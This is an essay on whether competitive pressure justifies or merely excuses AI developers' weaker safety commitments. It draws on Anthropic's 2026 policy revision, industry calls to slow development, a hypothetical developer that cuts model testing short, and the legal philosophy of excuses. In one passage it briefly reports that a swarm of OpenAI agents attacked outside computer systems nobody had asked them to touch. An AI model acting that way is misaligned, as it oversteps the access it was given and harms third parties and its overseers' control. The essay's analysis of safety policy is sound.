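# Competitive pressure as an excuse, not a justification, for weaker AI safety

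## How AI developers appeal to their rivals' conduct

AI companies compete for customers, staff and investment. Safety work takes time and money that a less careful rival can spend on getting ahead. Competitive pressure is the loss a developer expects if it takes more care than its rivals, whether of customers, of funding or, in the extreme case, of the whole business. Several AI developers have cited this pressure when they weakened a safety measure or declined to promise a stronger one. Moral philosophers and lawyers have long studied pleas of this kind, in which someone who falls short of a standard says that circumstances left little choice. Such a plea can mean that the act was right, or only that the person deserves less blame.

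Frontier AI developers train general-purpose models at or near the limit of what current AI can do. They include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI), as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. A model that can help a biologist design an experiment may also help someone make a weapon, and a model that can find flaws in software can help attack it. Much of the harm from such misuse would fall on people who have nothing to do with the company.

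### What a safety framework promises

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which tests and safeguards its most capable models need. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months, and more companies joined after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. The developer names a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving people with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon, and promises to add stronger safeguards if a model has it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three early policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development and release if the safeguards fell short.

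Developers made these promises voluntarily, although lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve developers and found their commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do or check whether it had kept its word. A company that copied every leading practice of its peers would have scored 54%, three times the median.

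Testing a frontier model properly is slow. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), staff had to work out how an attacker might use the model, then test a version without safety training, so that refusals could not hide its capabilities. They had to try to get dangerous help from it using the resources a realistic attacker would have, and forecast how much the results might worsen before the next round of testing. Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and decide what to do within about a month. Some evidence takes longer to gather. Anthropic (2026) reported, when announcing a later version of the policy, that laboratory studies of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended.

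Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With gaps this small, if a developer tests a new model for two months while a rival releases one, the developer's model may no longer be the best on sale.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

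Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under the 2025 text, if the company could not supply the protection a model needed, it would first try stopgap measures of equal strength. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater ability until it had the necessary security. But a footnote made an exception to the promise if a rival went ahead without equivalent safeguards.

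Anthropic replaced that text on 24 February 2026. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two lists instead of one. The first contains measures that Anthropic plans to carry out regardless of what others do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

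Anthropic's own list of safety measures and the industry-wide list were similar for the models of the time. Anthropic kept its existing protections against help with known biological and chemical weapons, and expected to keep meeting the industry-wide recommendation too. The lists differed on future models that could do the work of large research teams. Under the industry list, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a leading state, or the developer's own chief executive, could use such a model to cause catastrophe. Anthropic's own list included ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and published risk reports with outside review, but no guarantee about how safe such a model would be.

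Anthropic called its reason a collective action problem, one that no single party can solve alone, because the overall danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued without them, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world might end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

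Anthropic's announcement also gave reasons other than its rivals' conduct. The company wrote that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made for a weak public case, and that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some of the higher safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which judged that the strongest level of security for model weights was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but had rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It also reported that it had put its current level of safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, so its appeal to rivals was a forecast about future costs.

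The new text still requires Anthropic to delay if it has a highly capable model and good evidence that no competitor will soon have one. If every competitor with a model that capable can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, Anthropic must match them or wait. Neither rule covers a close race against a careless rival. If Anthropic goes ahead in such a race and argues mainly that it adds little to the risk others already impose, its board and the trust that oversees the company must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, and the 8 July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) kept the appendix on competitors.

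### The review of July 2026

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. The experts found that these three companies and Meta had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models neared a danger threshold, and that some now made the pledge depend on competitors. One reviewer wrote that OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements according to what rivals did. According to another comment, Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Reviewers also judged that Anthropic's retreat had undermined frameworks across the industry.

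WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which NPR's Illinois station also ran, reported the finding and said the companies were "quietly" backing away. That word does not fit Anthropic, which announced its change and gave its reasons the same day. The institute also campaigns on the subject. Its chair, Max Tegmark, accused the companies of "sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The grades are expert judgements made without fixed weights and based mostly on what companies choose to disclose. The finding about pauses is better supported, because anyone can compare Anthropic's old and new texts. But it concerns what the companies promise, and does not establish that any of them had cut short the tests on a particular model.

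The institute also noted that earlier in the year Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. None offered to go first, and each made this conditional on other well-funded developers, in China as well as the United States, stopping at the same time on terms that all could verify.

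### The calls for a slower pace

Many employees of AI developers described their employers' position in the same way. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means for everyone to slow down together.

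By early September the dispute had sharpened. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on controlling and monitoring its models to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the argument from rivalry to countries, saying that America could not pause because China would not. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported all three statements.

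On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to slow the rate at which it makes models more capable. He did so because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. He said Anthropic would immediately give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever its rivals did. But limits on the pace itself needed agreement among companies in democratic countries, and government support where such an agreement would be legally difficult. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law. Amodei argued that coordination would buy time for safety work while letting developers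 keep their commercial advantage. He also argued that American companies could give up no more than their lead over China, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

The heads of the other leading laboratories agreed within nine hours, according to the timeline in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to slow and promised evaluators the same access. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show that the appeal was a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Within days Altman said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but that pacing did not mean stopping, according to *Sam Altman*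 (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Bloomberg, 2026) reported that he accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides.

Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Martin wrote in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the weekend's statements. OpenAI postponed its share sale, and Altman said the reason was the amount of safety work still to do.

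Independent evaluators have since begun work inside Anthropic, according to Amodei (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment with its intended aims. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in so close a race and said that no incident had forced it. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

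Altman took OpenAI employees through three proposals for slowing down that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* stressed how hard it would be to get every frontier developer to agree on one. On 30 November, Altman called for limits on how far AI may surpass people in intelligence, to be relaxed as confidence in safety grows. Musk's and Hassabis's posts of 12 September contained no commitment that anyone could check.

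### Eight weeks cut to two

The public record mixes predictions about rivals with claims about what a careful company may ethically do, and outsiders can't easily tell what motivates the companies. A hypothetical case makes it possible to consider the moral question separately from those disputes.

Developer A has published a safety framework that promises eight weeks of testing before it releases any new frontier model. A has such a model ready when it learns that B, its closest rival, is about to release a model that has had much less testing. B has not threatened A or asked anything of it. But A's managers expect to lose customers, and perhaps then investors and staff, if A releases its model well after B. They cut the testing to two weeks and release the model. It later causes an accident that harms people who had no part in the decision.

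The figures are invented but plausible. The six weeks A saves match the delay Anthropic accepted in November. Three facts remain open because the answer may depend on them: how much A actually stood to lose, whether the missing tests would have found the fault, and whether A helped start the race it now complains about.

When the injured people ask A to account for itself, A might answer that it did the right thing, which philosophers call a justification. A would be claiming that B's release made two weeks of testing the proper amount, perhaps because a careful company that falls behind can no longer protect anyone.

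A might instead say "it was wrong, but you should blame us less". This concedes that A owed the public eight weeks and offers competitive pressure as an excuse.

A might instead say "the rule never applied to us", meaning that a promise of eight weeks cannot bind one developer while nobody holds its rivals to anything similar. On that view, there was no breach to justify or excuse.

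## What separates a justification from an excuse

*Justification*, an encyclopedia entry on criminal law, sets out three questions that criminal lawyers ask in a fixed order: Did the act break a valid rule? If so, was there a justification for breaking it? If not, is the person responsible for the wrong? Each of Developer A's three possible answers responds to a different question, and if A asks only for less blame, it has conceded that it broke a valid rule without justification.

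### The dropped tea tray

In *A Plea for Excuses*, J. L. Austin (1957) imagined someone who has dropped a tea tray. The person might explain that an emotional storm was about to break out, or that there was a wasp. The first explanation is a justification because it presents dropping the tray as sensible. The second is an excuse. Dropping the tray was still bad, but it would be unfair to describe it without mentioning the wasp.

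A justification is a reason that makes an act permissible even though acts of that kind are usually wrong. According to *Excuse, justification and collapse*, a paper on criminal law and morality, there is a real reason against a justified act, but other reasons outweigh or override it, so the act is not wrong all things considered. An excuse is a fact about the agent's situation that removes or reduces blame for an act that remains wrong. It does not change the balance of reasons for and against the act.

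Mitigation is a partial excuse, which reduces blame without removing it. Someone who drops a tray because of a wasp on the far side of the room has overreacted, but deserves less blame than someone who throws it. Austin thought that most excuses do no more than this, and get us "out of the fire into the frying pan". Someone who has broken a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness, which is itself a fault. Austin also noticed that people use "mitigation" for partial justifications as well as partial excuses. So a company that says competition "mitigates" its conduct could mean that it owed the public less or that it deserves less blame.

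An exemption applies to an agent whom nobody can hold responsible at all. A toddler who pulls the tray off the table is exempt and needs no excuse. Gardner, in *The Gist of Excuses*, counts infancy, profound mental illness and sleepwalking as exemptions, because people in these conditions do not act for reasons that anyone could assess. He argues that people who make excuses do the opposite of claiming exemption, because they present themselves as able to answer for what they did. A's managers can plainly answer for what they did, since they compared the drawbacks of waiting with those of going ahead and can say why they chose as they did.

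Austin wrote that in offering an excuse we admit the act was bad "but don't accept full, or even any, responsibility". This fits the person who drops a tray because of a wasp, since they hardly chose to let go. It doesn't fit A's managers well, because they cut the tests on purpose. Finkelstein, in *Duress*, observes that Austin's division leaves out a further plea, in which someone accepts responsibility and admits that the act was bad, but argues that it was understandable in the circumstances. Finkelstein counts this plea as a kind of excuse and includes in it duress, the defence of people who do wrong under threat. If competitive pressure excuses A at all, it must be an excuse of this kind.

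### Why an excuse works

Philosophers disagree about why such facts should reduce blame. In *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, Silver and Garofalo adopt the view that an excuse stops us from inferring, as we normally would from a wrongful act, that the agent bore the victim ill will or cared too little about them. Suppose Jill puts poison in Mary's tea. If it came from a bag labelled "sugar", and the label wasn't Jill's fault, we can no longer infer that she meant any harm.

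Competitive pressure is a less clear excuse than a false label, because A's managers knew they were leaving out six weeks of tests. It might still block the inference that they cared little about the people their model could hurt. They may have cared a good deal and still skipped the tests if waiting would have ruined the company, but the inference holds if waiting would only have meant one poor quarter. On this theory, it matters greatly how much the company stood to lose and how much risk its managers were willing to impose on others.

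An older version of the idea looks to the agent's character as a whole. *The Individualization of Excusing Conditions* (Fletcher, 1974) holds that we cannot infer what kind of person someone is from an act done under excusing conditions. Gardner objects to any theory on which an excuse shows that the act was "out of character". Being a coward consists in acting in a cowardly way, so even a person's first cowardly act counts towards their being a coward. An excuse must therefore show that the act was not cowardly to begin with. By the same reasoning, A cannot excuse a careless release by pointing to a long record of careful ones. The objection is weaker against Silver and Garofalo, who ask what this act showed about the agent's concern for this victim.

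On a different theory, an excuse shows that the agent lacked a fair opportunity to do better. George Fletcher, in the encyclopedia entry *Excuse*, asks whether it would be fair to expect the person to resist the pressure and refrain from the act, not whether the person could have resisted. A could have waited, since nothing prevented it from running the remaining tests. On this theory, whether it has an excuse depends on whether anyone could fairly demand that it accept the loss.

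Fletcher considers a utilitarian reason for refusing such pleas, which is that everyone might behave better if the law punished even people who gave way to great pressure. He replies that this sacrifices justice in the particular case to improve society. The utilitarian argument has some appeal where one company's lapse could injure thousands, but it concerns the benefits of blaming people and leaves open whether they deserve blame.

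Gardner's own theory is that someone with a valid excuse lived up to the standards of character we may properly expect. He imagines a young soldier at a checkpoint who has heard that terrorists may attack that day. When a motorist reaches for her documents, the soldier thinks she is going for a gun, panics and kills her. Gardner would judge him by how level-headed a soldier in that post should be, whereas some theorists would judge him by how level-headed he was able to be. A recruit may face a lower standard than a sergeant, but only because the role changes with rank and training. A soldier who cannot keep calm under threat is unfit for the job, and his inability does not lower the standard.

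This theory is the most demanding one for A. Under it, the managers must show the steadiness that people who build dangerous models ought to have, which is presumably more than we expect in most jobs. If they say the company's finances or culture made it unable to wait, they are describing a company unfit for its work. The approach suits frontier developers because they chose to enter the field and published their own accounts of its dangers. Its weakness is that the role is new and nobody has settled what it requires. Gardner thinks the law can settle on one of several defensible standards, as it does for drivers and company directors.

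The theories lead to the same verdict on Jill but can lead to different ones on A. A criminal-law textbook chapter, *§ 17.03 Underlying Theories of "Excuse"*, concludes that no single theory explains every excuse, and that some of them overlap. That seems right here too. Ignorance best fits the inference-blocking view, while pressure raises the question of what we can fairly expect, which is central to both Fletcher's and Gardner's accounts.

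### Is an excused person still blameworthy?

Silver and Garofalo say that excused agents are "blameworthy but not to be blamed". Fletcher instead holds that a valid excuse is logically incompatible with blameworthiness, and *Excuse, justification and collapse* likewise treats an excuse as a denial of some or all blameworthiness.

The disagreement affects what it means to excuse someone. In *Excuses, Excuses*, Baron distinguishes excusing from forgiving and pardoning. People who forgive usually think the other person deserved blame but give up their resentment anyway. If an excused agent remains blameworthy, excusing resembles forgiving. Gardner rejects the comparison, saying that people with a valid excuse do not need forgiveness or mercy.

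Fletcher's side has the stronger argument in Jill's case. Once we know about the label, it is hard to say what she would deserve blame for. Silver and Garofalo's formula fits better with another reason they give for excusing people, that we would hope to escape blame ourselves in the same situation. That reason for not blaming someone could apply even if the person did deserve blame. The act was wrong on either account, so even if A's managers were excused, they would still have owed the public eight weeks of tests.

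### What depends on the answer

An excuse and a justification may both spare A's managers from blame, but they have different consequences for everyone else.

One difference between a justification and an excuse is whether other people may help with the act or resist it. Fletcher illustrates this with prisoners who break out to escape violence. If the escape is justified, guards who know the facts may not use force to stop it. If the prisoners have only an excuse, the escape is still wrongful and the guards may resist it. Similarly, if company A were justified in releasing its model before finishing its tests, a regulator who ordered it to finish them would be obstructing a proper act. If A has only an excuse, the regulator may step in, and an engineer may refuse to prepare the release. An outside firm that helps A rush the release can't rely on A's excuse, because an excuse covers only those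 who were under the pressure.

Hurd (1999), in *Justification and Excuse, Wrongdoing and Culpability*, defends the rule that nobody may block a justified act, but concedes that a guard's role might require stopping even a justified escape. A regulator might have a similar duty, so the rule is a good guide but may have exceptions.

The answer also determines whether A has set a precedent. Hurd argues that an act that is right in one situation must be right in any morally similar one. So if B's imminent release makes two weeks enough for A, then A's release may make two weeks enough for a third developer, C, and C's may do the same for a fourth. An excuse sets no such precedent. Fletcher explains that justifications rest on norms addressed to the public, while excuses guide the officials who judge a person afterwards and leave the prohibition unchanged. Another chapter of the textbook, *§ 17.05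 Justification versus Excuse*, warns that confusing the two can present improper conduct as proper, leaving people without the guidance they need to choose the better path.

The distinction also matters to the people the model injured. On Hurd's account, if an act is right all things considered, nobody had a right that the agent refrain from it. If A's shorter test was right in that sense, the injured people were harmed, but their rights were not violated. A might regret the harm and offer help, but it would have no wrong to apologise for. If A has only an excuse, it wronged them, and they can reasonably ask for an apology and a remedy, since the pressure on A's managers is no reason for strangers to bear the harm.

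The last consequence is that A may do the same with its next model, in the same circumstances, if it acted rightly the first time, but should not if it only had an excuse. Fletcher notes that someone who successfully pleads ignorance in court, then leaves and repeats the offence, would clearly be guilty. He adds that a person's reliance on being excused is a good argument against excusing them. Gardner is stricter, holding that anyone who lets the prospect of an excuse guide their decision loses the excuse.

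A safety framework tells a company's staff what to do. If A's framework allowed shorter tests whenever a rival was about to release, the managers who wrote that clause would be claiming that shorter tests are acceptable in those conditions, and they would need a justification. They could not defend the clause by saying they expect to do wrong and expect the public to understand.

### Hard cases

The line between justification and excuse is less clear than these consequences suggest. Greenawalt (1986), in *Distinguishing Justifications from Excuses*, concluded that the law should not try to draw it comprehensively or precisely. Hurd, citing an earlier article, reports his view that an act is justified if the actor had good reasons for it at the time. For example, a woman might reasonably believe that a man circling her house has come to kill her and that shooting him is her only defence, when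 he is actually there to read the meter. Greenawalt would say that she was justified in shooting him, although he would also be justified in shooting back.

Hurd replies that the woman did wrong by shooting an innocent man, but that her reasonable mistake excuses her. We can't define a right act as one that the actor reasonably believes to be right, because the woman needs some idea of when killing is permissible before she can judge whether this is such a case. That is a good argument for a standard that does not depend on anyone's beliefs, but Hurd admits that ordinary speakers still call the woman "justified".

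A could make a mistake of the same sort. Suppose its managers had sound evidence that two weeks of testing would catch every serious fault, but the evidence proved false. The shorter test would be justified under Greenawalt's approach but wrong, though excused, under Hurd's. Under either approach, the managers don't deserve blame, and they may not rely on the evidence again once they know it was false. The approaches differ on what to call the first release and whether the people it injured suffered a wrong. A's actual managers have a weaker defense, since they cut the tests because of what B was doing and had learned nothing new about how long testing takes.

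The opposite case is a right act done for bad reasons. In Greenawalt's example, which Hurd also discusses, Sue sets out to murder David and shoots him without knowing that he was about to shoot her. Her shot was necessary to save her life, but that was not why she fired. Greenawalt denies her the defence. Hurd holds that she acted permissibly but with a guilty mind, and that the law should punish her for attempted murder. Lawyers have long disagreed about this. According to *Justifications and Reasons*, one camp asks whether sufficient reasons for the act existed, and the other asks whether the person acted for sufficient reasons.

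The case shows why a company's decision shouldn't be judged by its motive. A's early release might, by luck, have kept customers away from B's more dangerous model, even though A's managers thought only of market share. Their motives, good or bad, would not settle whether the release was right. Similarly, David Sacks suspected that the September calls for a slower pace were a bid to shape regulation. Even if he was correct, slowing down could still have been right.

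Austin found the plea of provocation ambiguous. It can mean that the other person's insult made me lose control, which is an excuse, or that the insult entitled me to retaliate, which is a justification. "Our rival forced our hand" is ambiguous in the same way.

A deeper worry is that every excuse might turn out to be a narrow justification. *Excuse, justification and collapse* starts from a witness who lies in court because a mobster has threatened to slash the witness's face. We may say the lie was wrong and still excuse the witness. But if we sympathise that much, why not say that lying in court is permissible when someone faces a credible threat that many people could not resist? Similarly, A could stop asking for understanding and propose a rule that developers may shorten tests when a rival's release threatens them with serious loss.

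The paper answers that, in criminal law, lawmakers and individuals may properly give different weight to the same reasons. A legislature deciding what to forbid must consider institutions such as the courts, which depend on honest testimony. We can't fairly expect a frightened witness to give those considerations their full weight. Similarly, whoever sets a safety testing standard for the whole industry has to consider what happens if every developer relaxes its tests when a rival does, while a manager who fears for the company may find that hard to keep in mind. The paper concedes, however, that outside the law, stopping the collapse probably requires a substantive view of what makes acts wrong. So the claim that A still owed eight weeks needs its own moral argument. The obvious one is that B's plans didn't make A's model any safer for the people it might hurt.

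Some scholars would drop the distinction. *Unjustified*, an essay on criminal law, argues that decades of theory have produced no practical consensus on the concepts or on how to classify the defences, and that the distinction does not help with either. Horowitz (1986), in *Justification and Excuse in the Program of the Criminal Law*, answered Greenawalt that the two defences have distinct roles and that the law should not blur them. The sceptics are more persuasive about courtrooms, where a defendant who succeeds with either defence may go free. But a developer has another model to test next year, and its rivals are watching what it gets away with, so it matters a good deal to them whether A did the right thing or did wrong under pressure. The distinction is unclear in the hard cases, but A's plea about B is not one of them, because A's managers knew the facts, gave way, and can say whether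 they think they were right.

### Sorting a company's statement

Most of what companies say about their rivals fits one of two patterns. A company offering an excuse admits that it fell short of what it ought to have done, would not tell another developer in its position to do the same, and does not mean to act that way again. A company offering a justification admits no shortfall, would tell any developer in its position to do the same, and means to act that way again. A company that fits the second pattern may instead be denying that the standard applied.

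Anthropic's explanation of its February 2026 policy is a justification, although the company's statement that it "cannot" commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone sounds like an excuse. Anthropic admitted no wrong, its argument against pausing alone would apply to any careful developer, and it wrote that argument's conclusion into a policy meant to guide its later decisions. Sympathy for a company in a difficult market does not support such a justification. Anthropic also argued that some safeguards may be impossible for any single company. If that is correct, no company had a duty to supply those safeguards alone, so there is no breach to justify or excuse.

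The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July also pointed to competitive pressure, but they did not accuse any company of wrongdoing or recommend racing. Their statement is therefore neither a justification nor an excuse, although a company might later cite it to support either. If A quoted the statement to the people its model had injured, A would still have to add that it should have finished the tests.

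## When rivals' conduct makes a weaker measure right

To justify its two weeks of testing, Developer A needs an argument that two weeks was the right amount. The most promising one appeals to the people A's model might hurt, and claims that they would have been in more danger if A had waited. It has four premises about the facts and one about morality:

1. B will release its model whatever A does.
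2. If A waits, users or influence will pass from A to less careful developers.
3. The total harm will then be greater than if A had released early.
4. A has no other option that would do less harm than an early release.
5. A developer may take whichever option leads to the least total harm.

If every premise of this lesser-harm argument holds, A may cut the tests. The argument doesn't rely on A's profits. Strangers would bear the risk for their own protection, rather than for the sake of A's business as they would if A pleaded hardship.

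### Whether rivals and customers would move

A has learned that B's release is imminent, so B will probably release this model whatever A does. It is less certain that rivals in general would go ahead regardless. Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. Altman and Musk had also welcomed Amodei's call for a slower pace. If B's plans depend partly on what A does, A can't treat them as fixed.

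A defender of A could reply that a favourable response commits nobody, and that some other company will usually be ready to release. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic said GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched its Mythos models at exploiting software flaws. But the timing of a rival's release matters. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, after strengthening its safeguards. In between, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. The delay gave those partners a head start, which they keep even if a rival later releases something similar.

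The Mythos delay is also evidence about customers. Amodei said that Anthropic probably lost a large part of its lead of several months because of the delay. Yet in September Karpf described Anthropic as winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row, so four months of restricted access evidently did not ruin the company. This is a single case, and Anthropic started with a lead, whereas A is level with B and might lose more. But A would need evidence from its own business that a six-week delay drives customers away.

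### A calculation with invented numbers

Suppose A and B have 50 million users each. For every million users, A's model causes 3 units of harm if A rushes and 1 if A tests it fully, while B's model causes 4. These numbers are invented, and a unit could be one serious injury a year. Let x be the number of users, in millions, who move to B if A waits to test fully.

If A rushes, no users switch, and the total harm is (50 × 3) + (50 × 4) = 350. If A waits and x million of its users switch to B, the total harm is (50 − x) × 1 + (50 + x) × 4 = 250 + 3x. Rushing does less harm only if x is greater than 33.3, which means more than two-thirds of A's users would have to leave.

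| What happens | Harm from A | Harm from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rushes | 150 | 200 | 350 |
| A waits and nobody leaves | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| A waits and 20 million leave | 30 | 280 | 310 |
| A waits and 40 million leave | 10 | 360 | 370 |

A's haste may also make B more careless. If B responds by cutting its own tests further, and its rate rises from 4 to 5, rushing leads to 150 + 250 = 400 units of harm. Waiting would be worse only if x were greater than 50, but A has only 50 million users, so in this case no loss of customers could make rushing safer.

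The argument is stronger when the rival is very dangerous. If B's rate stays the same whatever A does, rushing does less harm than full testing when the share of A's users who would leave is greater than (r − t) / (b − t), where r is A's rate if it rushes, t is A's rate after full testing, and b is B's rate. With the original numbers, that threshold is two-thirds. If B's rate were 11 instead of 4, it would fall to one-fifth, and rushing would do less harm if A would otherwise lose just over 10 million users.

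The length of the loss matters too. If 40 million users left for six weeks and then all came back, the average loss over a year would be under 5 million users. But some would stay with B, especially businesses that had rebuilt their products around its model, and A would have to estimate how many.

A real developer would have to show how many users would leave and for how long, how dangerous its rival's model is, and whether its own haste would make the rival more careless. It would also have to show how dangerous its own model is with and without the missing tests. Sales records might help it estimate how many users would leave. The danger of the rival's model is harder to estimate, because the developer cannot inspect that model before its release. The effect of skipping the tests is the hardest to estimate, because the developer would have used those tests to find out how dangerous its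 own model was.

### Options between rushing and waiting

Suppose A had a third choice besides rushing and waiting, which was to test for four weeks. This would lower its rate to 2 and lose it 10 million users. The total harm would be (40 × 2) + (60 × 4) = 320, which is less than the 350 from rushing or the 370 from a full delay that loses A 40 million users. So A can be wrong to rush even when rushing would do less harm than waiting.

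*When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (Green, 1991) proposes five conditions under which other people's conduct can justify joining in. Green counts a harm as unavoidable only after a reasonable and impartial weighing of the alternatives. An impartial weighing would include options that are worse for A's business, such as releasing the model to a limited group, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or switching off its most dangerous abilities until the tests were complete.

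A could also spend money instead of time. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced monitoring that checks all text its models process and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This takes about 20% more computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring cannot replace tests for every fault, but a company that has not considered paying for it can hardly say it had no better option.

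### "If we don't, someone else will"

The replacement argument is instead that abstaining is pointless because someone else will do the same thing. On this view, A's caution would achieve nothing, but it would not necessarily make matters worse. In a passage that Green quotes, the philosopher Kurt Baier reasons that if the only reason to refrain is to prevent a bad result, and the result will happen anyway, there is no reason to make the sacrifice.

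Jonathan Glover examined this reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). In one of his cases, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he refuses. Refusing the job therefore seems to make no difference when judged by its direct results.

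Whether the replacement argument works for A depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for a model that gives it, so if B's model has no safeguards, A's safeguards may protect nobody from that person. But A's model injured people by accident. They would have been unharmed if A had found the fault, and B's model would not have injured them instead. The argument therefore fails in A's case even if everything A says about B is true.

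Glover also looked for effects that the argument leaves out. For example, a person who joins in contributes to an amoral climate, which makes it easier for others to do the same. If A is known for caution, managers at other companies will conclude from its early release that even careful developers now ship after two weeks. Green accepts the point but thinks Glover counted only actual effects, on other people and on the agent's own character. Green would also ask what would follow if everyone knew that conduct of this kind was allowed. Under that test, keeping the shortened tests secret does not make them easier for A to justify.

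Another of Glover's cases concerns contributions that seem too small to matter. A hundred bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, and each bandit steals one lunch. The following week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl holds a hundred beans, and nobody would notice the loss of one. Every bandit can say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone, yet the villagers still lose their whole lunch. Glover concluded that if a hundred such acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it. By the same reasoning, ten developers who each add a risk too small to notice may together add a large one.

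### Does the smaller total settle it?

The lesser-harm argument also assumes that A may do whatever leads to the least total harm. Bernard Williams challenged this kind of assumption in 1973 with the case of a visitor who comes upon a captain about to execute twenty prisoners. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if the visitor shoots one. Williams thought the visitor should probably accept, but that this was not obvious and could not be settled by counting lives alone, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. If A rushes, any resulting accident is A's doing, whereas harm from B's model is mainly B's.

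Green draws a different lesson from Williams's case, which is that giving in to such offers invites others to make more of them. B has made A no offer, but the same worry applies, because a company that cuts its tests whenever a rival does lets the most reckless developer decide how much testing everyone does.

A has a fair reply to Williams. The visitor would have to pick out one prisoner and kill him, while A imposes a small risk on a very large number of people. If those people would face a greater risk from B's model, each of them has a reason to prefer that A rush. The reply is weaker if A's haste endangers one group to protect another. If A's model runs hospital equipment and B's does not, for example, patients could fairly ask why they should bear a risk that mostly protects other people. Where the same people face both risks, though, the moral premise seems sound, and the argument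 depends on whether its factual claims are true.

### OpenAI's clause on rival releases

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), includes a version of this reasoning. It covers models that could help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It provides for the case where another developer releases a model with a High or Critical level of one of these abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would raise the risk the world already faces and limit how far OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. This is closer to the replacement argument than to the fear of losing users.

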